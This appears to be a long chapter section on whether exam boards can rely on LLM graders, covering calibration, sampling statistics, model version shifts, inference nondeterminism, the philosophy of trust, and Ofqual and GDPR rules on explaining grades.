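New Zealand's practice of sending low-confidence scripts to examiners works only if the grader's low confidence is a good sign that the mark is wrong. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems of this kind, whose developers chose the confidence threshold by testing on answers that people had already marked. For this to work as intended, the grader's confidence needs to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

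Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested three measures of confidence on seven open models that judged whether answers to chemistry and other science questions met a point in a rubric. The measures were the model's stated confidence, the vote count when it judged the same answer five times, and the probability it assigned to its verdict. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, differing from the actual success rate by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for voting and 24 for probabilities.

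The models were still badly overconfident. About 86% of the scores from stated confidence and probabilities exceeded 0.8, but the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. The five votes were unanimous in nearly 90% of cases, so disagreement among them could seldom flag an error. If the board wanted no more than 5% of the unreviewed verdicts to be wrong, even the best runs could have exempted only 11% to 20% of the answers from review. At that rate, examiners would have to read at least 8,000 of the 10,000 essays. Stronger commercial models may do better, but the board would have to check this on its own scripts before using the grader's confidence to choose which essays get a second reading.

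Disagreement between models may also be a warning sign. In the physics study, the 20% of school and textbook questions on which the five models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total error. For the essays, picking scripts by disagreement worked worse than picking them at random. Models that disagree on a question with one right answer cannot all be right, whereas two different marks for an essay may both be defensible.

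### Separating severity from other biases

A table of average differences cannot show whether a grader is harsh on one group of candidates or harsh on short essays, which that group happens to write. At AISI, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, proposed a statistical framework for separating such influences. It treats each score as the result of several factors and estimates how much each one contributes. The simplest version compares a human and an automated grader on the same work:

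φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

φ is a position on a continuous scale of quality, which the model divides into the available marks. "Grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, so the difference in severity between them is 2β₁. Researchers can add terms for an essay's length or for the individual essay, and terms that combine these with the grader. A board could also add a term that combines the grader with the candidate's first language, to estimate whether the automated grader is harsher than examiners towards one group in particular, after allowing for its general severity and for essay length.

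The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each influence instead of a single estimate. The board could decide in advance that a difference of less than half a mark does not matter, and accept the grader only if the whole range falls within that limit. This test is stricter than finding no significant bias, which can happen because the sample was too small.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, in which a fictional researcher marks 100 answers and compares the marks with an autograder's. The examples explain the method but provide no evidence about any real grader. The framework estimates the effects of only those factors that someone thinks to include. And because it compares the grader with human markers, it would not reveal a bias that both share.

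### What 300 scripts can establish

Suppose the board takes a random sample of 300 scripts, has a senior panel mark them, and finds that every pass/fail decision the grader made was correct. The grader could still have an error rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct decisions is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out only the error rates that would make the result less likely than that. So a perfect score on 300 scripts is compatible with 100 wrong results among the 10,000 candidates.

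In general, the highest error rate e that remains compatible with n correct decisions in a row satisfies:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

If a grader makes no errors on a random sample of n scripts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by n. Suppose 1,000 of an exam board's 10,000 candidates speak English as an additional language. A random sample of 300 scripts will include about 30 from that group. Even if the grader marked all 30 correctly, its error rate for the group could still be about 10%, which would mean nearly 100 wrong results. To bring the limit down to 1%, the board would need to check 300 scripts from the group and find no errors. It can do this by deliberately sampling more of the group's scripts, then giving each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

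A real sample will usually contain errors. If the grader got 30 of the 300 scripts wrong, the best estimate of its accuracy would be 90%, with a plausible range of about 86% to 93%. The number of wrong results among all the candidates could then be about 700 to 1,400. Having the grader mark the same 300 scripts ten times would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the scripts nobody tested.

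### When the examiners disagree

One objection to any such record is that the reference marks are uncertain. The 2018 update of Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* estimated the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the grade a senior examiner's marking would produce. The estimates ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual noted that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, so the chance of a legitimate grade is somewhat higher. According to Sherwood, writing in the education magazine SecEd, Ofqual has published these figures by subject only once.

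Uncertain reference marks can make a grader look worse than it is. If the grader gets 90% of pass/fail decisions right, the reference marks are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will agree on only 86% of decisions. But if both overrate long essays, they will agree more often than that, and the grader will look better than it should. The board can estimate the uncertainty by having several examiners mark each test script independently and reporting how far they differ from one another and from the grader. This will not expose a bias that all the examiners share, so the board also needs experiments such as padding the essays.

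Disagreement among human raters also does not always explain a poor result. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 answers written by a small language model. The average correlation between any two people's ratings was 0.97. Two small automated judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the people's average ratings, although the judges repeated their own scores exactly 97% and 92% of the time.

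Where examiners barely agree, as on the physics essays, a record cannot show that a grader ranks work correctly, because there is no reliable ranking to compare it with. The board would have little basis for trusting its human marks either. It should rewrite the question or the mark scheme before deciding whether people or software should do the marking.

### When the candidates or the model change

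A record also describes last year's candidates, and this year's may be different. In Guo's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 28% of the previous year's papers that it did not claim to recognise, but 82% of a sample from the new year. The new papers seem to have been only moderately better. Five models placed them 9 to 20 percentile points higher on average, but Opus 4.6 had a low threshold for acceptance, so this shift moved many of them above it. An exam board could see a similar jump in passes if a slightly stronger cohort had many candidates near the pass mark.

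Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that boards monitor human examiners during marking by mixing scripts that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile. These seed scripts typically make up about 5% of the total, and the examiner does not know which ones they are. Giving an automated grader the same seed scripts every year would reveal a change in the model but not a change in the candidates. To detect a change in the candidates, examiners would have to mark a fresh random sample of each year's scripts before the results go out, without seeing the grader's marks. At 5%, that would be 500 of the board's 10,000 essays.

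Changing the model has a larger effect. On 183 randomly chosen conference papers, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 60 papers, the figure fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Even after the Opus models were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, their acceptance rates differed by 79 percentage points on a smaller sample. They agreed much more on which papers were stronger, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers.

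Some of the old record may therefore still be useful after an update, depending on what has changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open models on proposals for machine learning research and found a different kind of change in each:

- **The whole scale moved.** Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. A board can correct the average by recalibrating, though individual marks will still differ.
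- **The order changed.** Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No adjustment to the old marks can reproduce the new order, so a board would have to re-mark the work or keep the old version.
- **The scores stopped discriminating.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A board should not use such a grader at all.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls, on work of known quality, to tell these cases apart before a new version marks work that counts. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the check then gave suitable diagnoses for two further pairs of commercial models. A board could also require its supplier to keep one version available until the appeals are over. Otherwise, the board might lose access during marking, as Sunkavalli did during a study when the provider withdrew Claude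 Sonnet 4.

### What an explanation adds to a thin record

The record will always contain little data on some cases, such as a new version of the model, an unusual type of question or a small group of candidates. Relying on the grader's explanations to fill these gaps is risky. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, wrote a different, apparently well-tailored rationale for each proposal while giving nearly all of them the same score. Someone reading the rationales one at a time would have had little reason for concern, but counting the scores revealed the fault.

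Accurate criticisms also do not determine where the pass mark should fall. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 typically listed 12 weaknesses in a paper and Opus 5.5 listed 27. Another model checked a sample of these against the papers and found support for 87% of Opus 4.6's criticisms and 83% of Opus 5.5's. An editor who checked each review for accuracy would have approved of both versions, although one accepted about six times as many papers as the other.

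Still, reasons can contain information that the scores lack. When Zhang and Yang asked Mistral Small 3.2 to list a proposal's defects without scoring it, the model listed more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. An examiner could have used those lists and ignored the scores. Guo similarly recommends that models find possible problems and rank papers, and that people decide how much the problems matter.

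A grader's rationales can also suggest biases that examiners can test for by rewriting essays, even when the group is small. Suppose the grader made the right pass/fail decision for all 30 candidates who speak English as an additional language, but often criticised their phrasing. Examiners could rewrite the criticised phrases, have the grader mark the essays again, and compare each essay's two marks. This could reveal that the phrasing consistently lost candidates one or two marks, which the pass/fail decisions alone would not show.

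The rationales for known errors are also worth reading. The grader is right on only 40% of the 500 essays in unusual forms. A random sample of 300 scripts would include about 15 of these essays, which would account for about nine of the 30 errors. If the rationales for those nine listed the lack of a conventional structure as a fault, an examiner might notice what the essays had in common. The board could then have examiners mark another 100 such essays to find out how often the grader gets them wrong.

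## Whether random variation in output undermines justified reliance

An automated grader with a good record can still give the same essay 19 on one run and 20 on the next. Critics who call language models "stochastic" often mean this inconsistency. Others are making a more basic complaint, that a model which only continues text does not judge essays at all. Either complaint could be right without the other. A model without any randomness would still be continuing text, and an examiner who understood every essay but tossed a coin over doubtful marks would still be judging, though inconsistently.

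The argument from inconsistency has three premises:

1. A grade should depend only on the work and the standard.
2. A stochastic grader's grades also depend on chance.
3. Nobody can have good grounds for expecting correct grades from a process that depends on chance.

The conclusion is that a board cannot justifiably rely on such a grader. The third premise is doubtful. Laboratories routinely rely on instruments with random error, because they know how large the error usually is and can repeat a measurement when it matters. A board could treat a grader the same way, but repeating the grading helps with only some kinds of variation.

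### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the program draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so a grader that would otherwise give 19 on half its runs, and 18 or 20 on the rest, should give 19 every time.

Commercial services still return different text for the same prompt at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out. The company's researchers trace this largely to rounding, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out their explanation. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. If a computer kept three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it there. Adding the two 4s first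 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. How busy the service is can therefore very slightly change the calculations behind an essay's mark. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text continues from there.

The effect is easy to reproduce. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines sent one request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, which began to diverge at about the 103rd token. After the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that this fix has begun to appear in the software that runs models on servers.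 The variation also depends on the number format. In the tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely token fluctuated roughly 4 to 11 times as much with a common format called BF16 as with FP16, which rounds more finely. A board that rents a model may not know which format its supplier uses.

The wording of the prompt is another source of variation, though it stays the same from run to run if the board uses one prompt for every essay. An unlucky choice among prompts that mean the same thing affects all 10,000 candidates. Marking each essay nine times with the same prompt would not reveal the problem, so the board would have to compare several wordings.

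Boards can make every run come out the same by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, but this repeats one draw without making it more representative. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result "fixed randomness". They calculated the agreement among three judges 100 times, changing only the seed, and it ranged from 0.167 to a perfect 1. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar drawback when a model writes its reasons before the mark. The model picks the most likely word at each step, and the resulting mark may differ from the one it would give most often if it sampled its words at random.

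### How often graders disagree with themselves

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning problems. Each model judged each pair 50 times. The flip rate, the share of runs that departed from a model's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. It exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the tasks and reached 56% on one; a rate above 50% was possible because the models could also declare a tie. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though on one task the runs still split evenly.

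These figures probably overstate the randomness in ordinary marking because Yagubyan, as a stress test, chose answers of nearly equal quality, which the models scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% without any randomness in its output, and GPT-4o-mini did tend to favour the first answer. Yagubyan attributes the disagreements at temperature zero to numerical effects on the servers, but the shuffling could explain some of them. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but each majority came from only 20 runs, so some of the changes on closely balanced tasks may be due to chance.

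*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found much more consistent graders. Frohn, who works for the educational non-profit Khan Academy, used 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Four models from OpenAI and Google decided whether each student had met two or three criteria, and repeated every decision up to seven times at temperature 1. The models' agreement with themselves, measured by a version of kappa for several ratings, ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Two runs of the least consistent model therefore disagreed on at most about 6% of decisions, and two runs of the most consistent model on at most about 2%.

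The tasks account for much of the difference between the two studies. Frohn's models checked whether a student had made a definite point, one criterion at a time, while Yagubyan's had to choose between two good answers. Frohn's models were also newer, and they had no pair of answers whose order could be shuffled. In Yagubyan's study, the flip rate averaged 2.9% on about half the tasks and 23.6% on the rest. Variation seems to be concentrated in close calls, which in an exam are the scripts near the pass mark. A grader could repeat 98% of its pass/fail decisions across 10,000 essays and still be erratic on the few hundred where a mark or two decides the result.

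Consistency did not make Frohn's graders accurate. Their agreement with the majority of three human raters was only 0.56 to 0.76, and a vote among seven runs raised it by no more than 0.02. Frohn cites a study by Xue and colleagues in which voting among five runs also made almost no difference, because each model misapplied the rubric in the same way from run to run. Yagubyan found that a vote among 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average, but that majority is only the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

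Removing randomness can reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with the human raters fell from 0.75 at temperature 1 to 0.56 at temperature zero. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well at both settings. A board that chose temperature zero because it looked more rigorous might get less accurate marks.

### One mark above the pass line

Suppose an essay deserves 21 out of 40, one mark above the pass line of 20, and the grader gives it 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. That much variation is plausible, since the scores that Yagubyan's models gave to single answers varied by about 0.6 points out of 10, equivalent to 2.4 out of 40. If the marks follow a bell curve, the candidate fails on 31% of runs.

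Averaging helps because high and low marks tend to cancel out. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the mean of n runs is:

2 / √n

The mean of four runs has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of nine has one of about 0.67. The second row of the table shows what happens if the grader is steadily two marks too harsh, so that it gives the same essay 19 on average:

| Grader's average mark for the essay | Fails on one run | Fails on the mean of four | Fails on the mean of nine |
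|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (correct) | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| 19 (two marks too harsh) | 69% | 84% | 93% |

Averaging nine runs of an unbiased grader removes most of the bad luck in a candidate's mark, but if the grader is harsh, averaging removes the good luck that would sometimes have offset the harshness. Because averaging does not reduce bias, repeated marking made Sunkavalli's graders steadier but not accurate.

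Nine runs of all 10,000 essays would cost between $90 and $10,800 at the prices Fox and colleagues found, but not every essay needs them. An essay that averages 28 has almost no chance of failing on a single run, so the board could use the extra runs only for essays marked near 20. It should rerun essays on both sides of the pass mark. If it gave a second run only to essays that failed, and accepted a pass on either run, an essay that the grader correctly marks at 19 on average would pass 52% of the time instead of 31%.

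### How much human markers vary

Human marking also depends on chance, because candidates do not choose their examiner. In Frohn's study, three trained raters applied the same checklist, with notes and examples for every criterion. Their agreement averaged about 0.78 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 across criteria. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which people comparing chatbots' answers agreed 81% of the time in one setting and 66% in another. For whole qualifications, Ofqual's estimates imply that candidates in one English subject had only slightly more than a 50% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given.

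Repeated runs of each of Frohn's models agreed more closely than the raters did, but the comparison is unfair because repeated runs resemble one examiner re-marking the same script, while the raters were different people. Writing about legal uses of language models, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert similarly argue that variation between a model's answers is like the variation in one person's replies to a repeated question, and does not show how far a population of speakers would differ. Nine runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for nine examiners, whose individual biases would partly cancel out.

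A more consistent grader can be worse for some candidates. Suppose a candidate takes six papers. If six examiners mark them, a lenient one may offset a harsh one. If one model marks all six and is harsh on the candidate's style of writing, the candidate loses marks on every paper. Every exam system, including one with human examiners, depends partly on chance, so some dependence on chance does not rule out justified reliance. A board still has to measure how much its own grader varies.

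### When variation matters for trust

*Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems* (Chien and Danks, 2025) gives the fullest philosophical treatment of the problem. Chien and Danks hold that you are justified in trusting a system only if you have good grounds to expect it to support your relevant values. A system that nearly always does so but occasionally and unpredictably fails is particularly dangerous, because its good behaviour leads people to drop their precautions. They argue that such variation weakens each of the usual grounds for trust.

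People often learn what a system values by observing what it does. Random variation makes each output weaker evidence of those values, and one person may never see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. A board sees far more outputs, but would still need about 30,000 faultless runs to rule out a fault more common than that. Chien and Danks accept that auditors can estimate a system's values statistically from its behaviour, though those values may differ between kinds of task.

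People also trust others because of their roles. A patient trusts a new doctor because doctors are supposed to put the patient's health first. Most AI systems have no such established role, and one that recommends different treatments for the same patient on different days would fit a doctor's role poorly. An examiner's role likewise includes giving the same marks to work of the same quality. Chien and Danks also warn of a circle where the public trusts a system because a regulator approved it, while the regulator keeps approving it because the public seems content.

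People rely on others' experience with a system. If it served your friend well, you would normally expect it to serve you well too, but a stochastic system may behave differently for you even in the same circumstances. This is a good reason to discount one friend's experience, but a weaker reason to discount the experience of thousands of people, which amounts to an evaluation record if someone checks the results.

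Developers could respond by removing the variation that users see. Chien and Danks object that this would sacrifice useful variety, for example in creative work, and could make one of several acceptable answers look like the only one. A board has no use for variety in marks, but the second objection still applies. If a grader always returns 19 for an answer, the board cannot tell from the mark that the grader would sometimes have returned 21 had the variation been left in.

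Developers could display the variation and let users control it with a dial. A single dial would treat variation in how the system interprets a request the same as variation in some detail of the output. A separate dial for each source of variation would overwhelm most users, and some might take the need for so much adjustment as a sign that the system is unstable.

Chien and Danks therefore redefine a stochastic system as one whose outputs for a fixed input vary at or above the level of description that matters to the user, or in ways beyond the user's knowledge. In their running example, a user wants only a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich. It does not matter to this user that the bread differs from one picture to the next, but it does matter if the sandwich is sometimes uncooked or has a kitten between the slices.

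Whether a grader counts as stochastic seems to depend on which differences in its output matter to the people using it. If it always gives an essay 19 but words its comments differently, it is not stochastic for a board that cares only about marks. If it alternates between 27 and 28, and both are passes, it is stochastic for a university that ranks applicants by their marks but not for an employer who asks only whether the candidate passed. This would explain why a single figure for consistency cannot show whether a grader is consistent enough.

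The part of the definition about users' knowledge is less helpful. Chien and Danks imagine a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather. It follows a fixed rule but counts as stochastic for an owner who does not know that rule. A grader would presumably also count as stochastic if its supplier had quietly replaced the model. Averaging several runs would not correct for the replacement, so the board would still have to find out whether chance or a hidden cause was changing the marks.

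They propose comparing values directly, and argue that if a system's values match the user's for a given task, the system is trustworthy however random it is. They doubt that developers can ask people for their values and build them in, because people often cannot state their values and may change them. They also argue that training on human feedback captures only the preferences that people's reactions reveal. They suggest "latent value modeling", which starts from a causal diagram of everything that shapes an output and how people use it. The diagram shows how the user's values affect the goal, the prompt and the reading of the answer. It also separates the influence of the system's training data, the developer's restrictions and the default instructions. Researchers would then estimate the values at work at each point, either by inferring them from behaviour or by changing one element,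 such as the training data, and holding the rest fixed.

Chien and Danks have not built such a model, and they acknowledge serious obstacles. Inference would need a great deal of data and might produce quantities that do not resemble any human value. Small controlled tests might not generalise to the many settings where people use language models. A board that rents its grader could not change the training data in any case. A grader could also embody exactly the board's values and still misread essays, which the principle does not address.

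An exam board can decide which differences in output matter, such as pass or fail, then run each of its test scripts through the grader ten times and count how often those differences occur.

### Why chance is harder on explanations than on records

An evaluation record describes how a grader performs over many essays, so it can account for randomness. Suppose the board tests its grader on a random sample of scripts, running each one once, as it will in the live exam. If 90% of the pass/fail decisions are correct, that figure already reflects the candidates who passed or failed by chance. The board can predict how many results will be wrong without knowing how much of the 10% error is due to chance. It only has to use the grader the way it tested it, because accuracy measured on nine-run averages does not apply to single runs.

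A board can also disclose the values behind its grading when the grader's output is somewhat random. Suppose it says that it fails essays with less than a 75% chance of deserving a pass. It can add that its grader applies this threshold imprecisely, and publish how often the result changes between runs.

Random variation can average out over many grades, but an explanation concerns only one. Suppose an unbiased grader fails an essay on 31% of runs. A failing run might produce the comment that the ending is abrupt, while a passing run might produce praise for the ending's restraint. Both comments could be faithful accounts of their own runs. But if the candidate asks why they failed when they might have passed, the true answer is random variation. A rationale is very unlikely to include this, since a single run contains no information about the others.

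Averaging makes the mark fairer but does not explain it. If nine runs give an essay an average of 19.6, the board has nine rationales, none of them written to justify 19.6. It could publish the one whose mark is closest, but it would be choosing that explanation after seeing the result.

A checker who reads a good case for a grade of 19 will not know that another run produced an equally good case for 21. This problem remains even if a rationale is only a case for the grade, which can be sound whether or not another run would have produced it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues along these lines that a model's explanation can be a correct account of the subject without tracing the mechanism, and suggests that people explain themselves in much the same way.

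The board can learn from this variation by comparing the rationales. If criticism of the ending appears in eight of nine runs, the grader probably responds to the ending fairly consistently, and an examiner could check whether the criticism is fair. A criticism that appears only once is more likely to be due to chance. Even a recurring reason may be unfaithful, because a model may produce the same plausible reason on every run regardless of what determined the grade. The board would still need to test the reason by changing the ending and checking whether the grade changes.

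### The case against language models in court

Judges face a similar problem when they ask a language model what a legal text means. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the practice is not yet fit for use in court. In *Snell*, an American insurance case they discuss, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT answered that it did, but GPT-3.5 answered that it did not when Grimmelmann and his co-authors asked it the same questions.

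They traced the difference to chance wording in the model's first answer. If its definition ended with the phrase "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it. The definitions hardly differed in substance. If a grader writes comments before its mark, a chance choice of adjective in the first sentence might similarly lower the mark.

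Grimmelmann and colleagues concede that statistics can manage this kind of random variation. They worry more about influences that repetition cannot remove. With Newsom's wording, GPT-3.5 answered yes twice as often as no. When they asked "whats landscaping mean?" instead, it answered no six times as often as yes. In a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, one OpenAI model favored one reading by more than 100 to 1, and a later model favored the opposite reading by more than 2 to 1. These models are old, but a court that consulted newer ones would still have to show that the wording and the version did not decide the case.

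An answer that never varies could still measure the wrong thing. To check this, a court would need an accepted answer to compare it with, and in a disputed case there may be none. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27. Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. As Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, someone who takes that view can no longer use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy. An exam board is better placed to check accuracy because it can get reference marks from a senior panel.

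Their remaining argument applies more directly to rationales. A well-reasoned judicial opinion used to be good evidence that the judge had reasoned well, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A language model can now write one for either side on request, so the opinion is no longer good evidence of the reasoning behind it. They compare law with mathematics. A valid proof is still valid if it came to its author in a dream, but a ruling is not legitimate if the judge chose the winner arbitrarily and then wrote a flawless opinion. A grade resembles the proof insofar as it measures an essay, since the board can check it whatever its origin. But how the board reached the grade may also matter insofar as it is an official decision about a candidate.

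### Whether continuing text can be judging

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection to stochastic models. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which each step depends on learned probabilities. They argue that this process distinguishes likelier continuations from less likely ones, but not true ones from false ones. They compare human and machine judgment at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. For instance, people start from perception and experience, while models start from text. In their view, models must also always produce an output, whereas people can notice that they do not know something and withhold judgment.

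They call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. Applied to grading, their argument is that a verdict deserves reliance as a judgment only if something evaluated the work. In their view, a language model evaluates nothing, so its marks are not judgments, however plausible they look. They hold that Epistemia persists even when the outputs are correct, so better accuracy would not help.

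One reply is to dispute the claim that the model evaluates nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recalls the metaphor of the "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced to warn against inferring understanding from fluent language alone. The warning is sound, but it does not show that fluent models lack understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so, and that sophisticated internal mechanisms can develop during training. The probes that found information about essay quality inside Huang and colleagues' models fit this view, though they did not show that the models used that information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that failures on particular tasks would prove a lack of understanding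 only if understanding were all or nothing.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but not the kind that people get from experience. Functional understanding is enough for a board, which needs a grader whose marks for stories about a surprise visitor respond to the qualities in the mark scheme, even if the grader does not know what it is like to be surprised by one.

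Cabitza and Colombo (2026) give a different reply in *Beyond Epistemia*, granting that the model does not judge but denying that this settles the matter. They accept the warning about plausible language but consider the comparison behind it unfair, because it sets a person with a body, colleagues and institutions against a model without the people who prompt it, check it and answer for its use. Human judgment is often poor too, they point out, and much of its reliability comes from records, replication and review. A telescope does not perceive and a statistical procedure does not understand its variables, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control the inputs, test the results and take responsibility for them. Cabitza and Colombo conclude that assessment should cover the whole practice, not the model alone.

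This is the better reply for an institution because it does not depend on what happens inside the model. If examiners write the mark scheme, a senior panel marks a random sample blind, statisticians compare the results and someone has the power to withdraw the grader, then people have evaluated the grading, even if the model has evaluated nothing. But only the checks actually in place can justify relying on the grader, and a respected organisation does not supply them merely by adopting a language model.

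Quattrociocchi and colleagues are therefore right about boards whose staff read a few hundred fluent rationales, find them sensible and approve the marks without testing them. Such a board has replaced evaluation with plausibility throughout its practice, and setting the temperature to zero would not change that.

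## The reasons owed to people who are graded

A board that has tested its grader carefully can show auditors that the marks are generally right. A candidate who failed with a mark of 19 may still feel that the board owes them something more, because none of that evidence is about their essay.

### Whether an accurate grade can wrong a candidate

Suppose an essay deserves 19 out of 40, the grader gives it 19, and the board sends the candidate only the number. On one view, the candidate has no complaint, because they had a right to a correct grade and got one. Nobody expects the machine that scans a multiple-choice answer sheet to justify the score. Explaining correct grades also costs money and takes time that examiners could spend looking for wrong ones.

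On the opposite view, a grade is an official decision as well as a measurement. Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, which draws on accounts of qualifications as a social contract, describes students who spend years preparing, expecting experts to apply the published criteria to their work. A grader that counts words might give this essay 19 because it is short. The candidate would then get the right mark from a process that ignored the criteria, much as a defendant might get the right verdict from a judge who tossed a coin.

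A defender of unexplained grades can reply that the word-counting grader wrongs candidates by how it marks, and that the lack of an explanation does not add to the wrong. That seems correct, but a candidate who receives only a number cannot tell whether the grader applied the criteria. The multiple-choice example is misleading here because, unlike essays, multiple-choice answers can be compared with a published key.

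A better argument for giving reasons starts from the candidates whose grades are wrong. Suppose 500 candidates fail with a mark of 19, and 50 of them deserved to pass. Neither the board nor the candidates know which 50, so the board can be sure of giving them reasons only by offering reasons to all 500, including the 450 whose grades are correct. Even someone who thinks that an accurate, unexplained grade wrongs nobody can therefore support a general right to reasons. The argument also suggests that candidates need reasons they can compare with their essay and the mark scheme, and access to someone who can change the grade. They need an account of the model's workings only where it would reveal an error that the essay and the mark scheme would not.

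### What Ofqual requires

In England, the board could not let a model mark the 10,000 essays alone, no matter how accurate it was or what rationale it gave. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a learner's attainment. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) confirms that using AI as the sole marker breaks Ofqual's rules because they require human judgement.

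Adding an examiner's signature may not meet this requirement either. Williamson reports a legal argument that AI remains the decision-maker if a person automatically approves its decision, for instance on an employer's instructions. But if examiners read every essay properly, most of the savings from automated grading disappear.

Ofqual's rules also require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence. Williamson points out that a board could prove it had given a model the whole essay, but not that the mark depended on more than the first half. The board could test this by replacing the second halves of some essays with much weaker writing and checking whether the marks fell. Reading the model's rationales would be a poor substitute, since they may not reflect what produced the mark.

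The assessment researchers Ferrara and Qunbar, whom Williamson discusses, propose accepting automated scores if a significant portion of the features behind them are explainable and relevant, and if the scores are at least as accurate as human ones. Williamson notes that nobody has settled what counts as "significant" or "explainable". Even with agreed definitions, the standard would mainly serve the people who approve a grader. A candidate whose result depended on the unexplained features would still get no explanation of it. Williamson raises a similar concern, that a system could satisfy experts while students and the public remained unable to understand it.

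### The procedure "actually applied"

A board in the European Union would also have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Exam scripts and examiners' comments count as personal data under EU law (Nagl, 2026, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*). The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

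The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the real assessment had led to the refusal.

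The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a list of every computational step is enough. Complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. If the organisation objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

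Dun & Bradstreet had already told the customer something about its method, but the CJEU held that it must explain how it reached the result in the actual assessment. That requires a faithful process explanation. A grader's own rationale would meet this requirement only if the board had evidence that the rationale was faithful.

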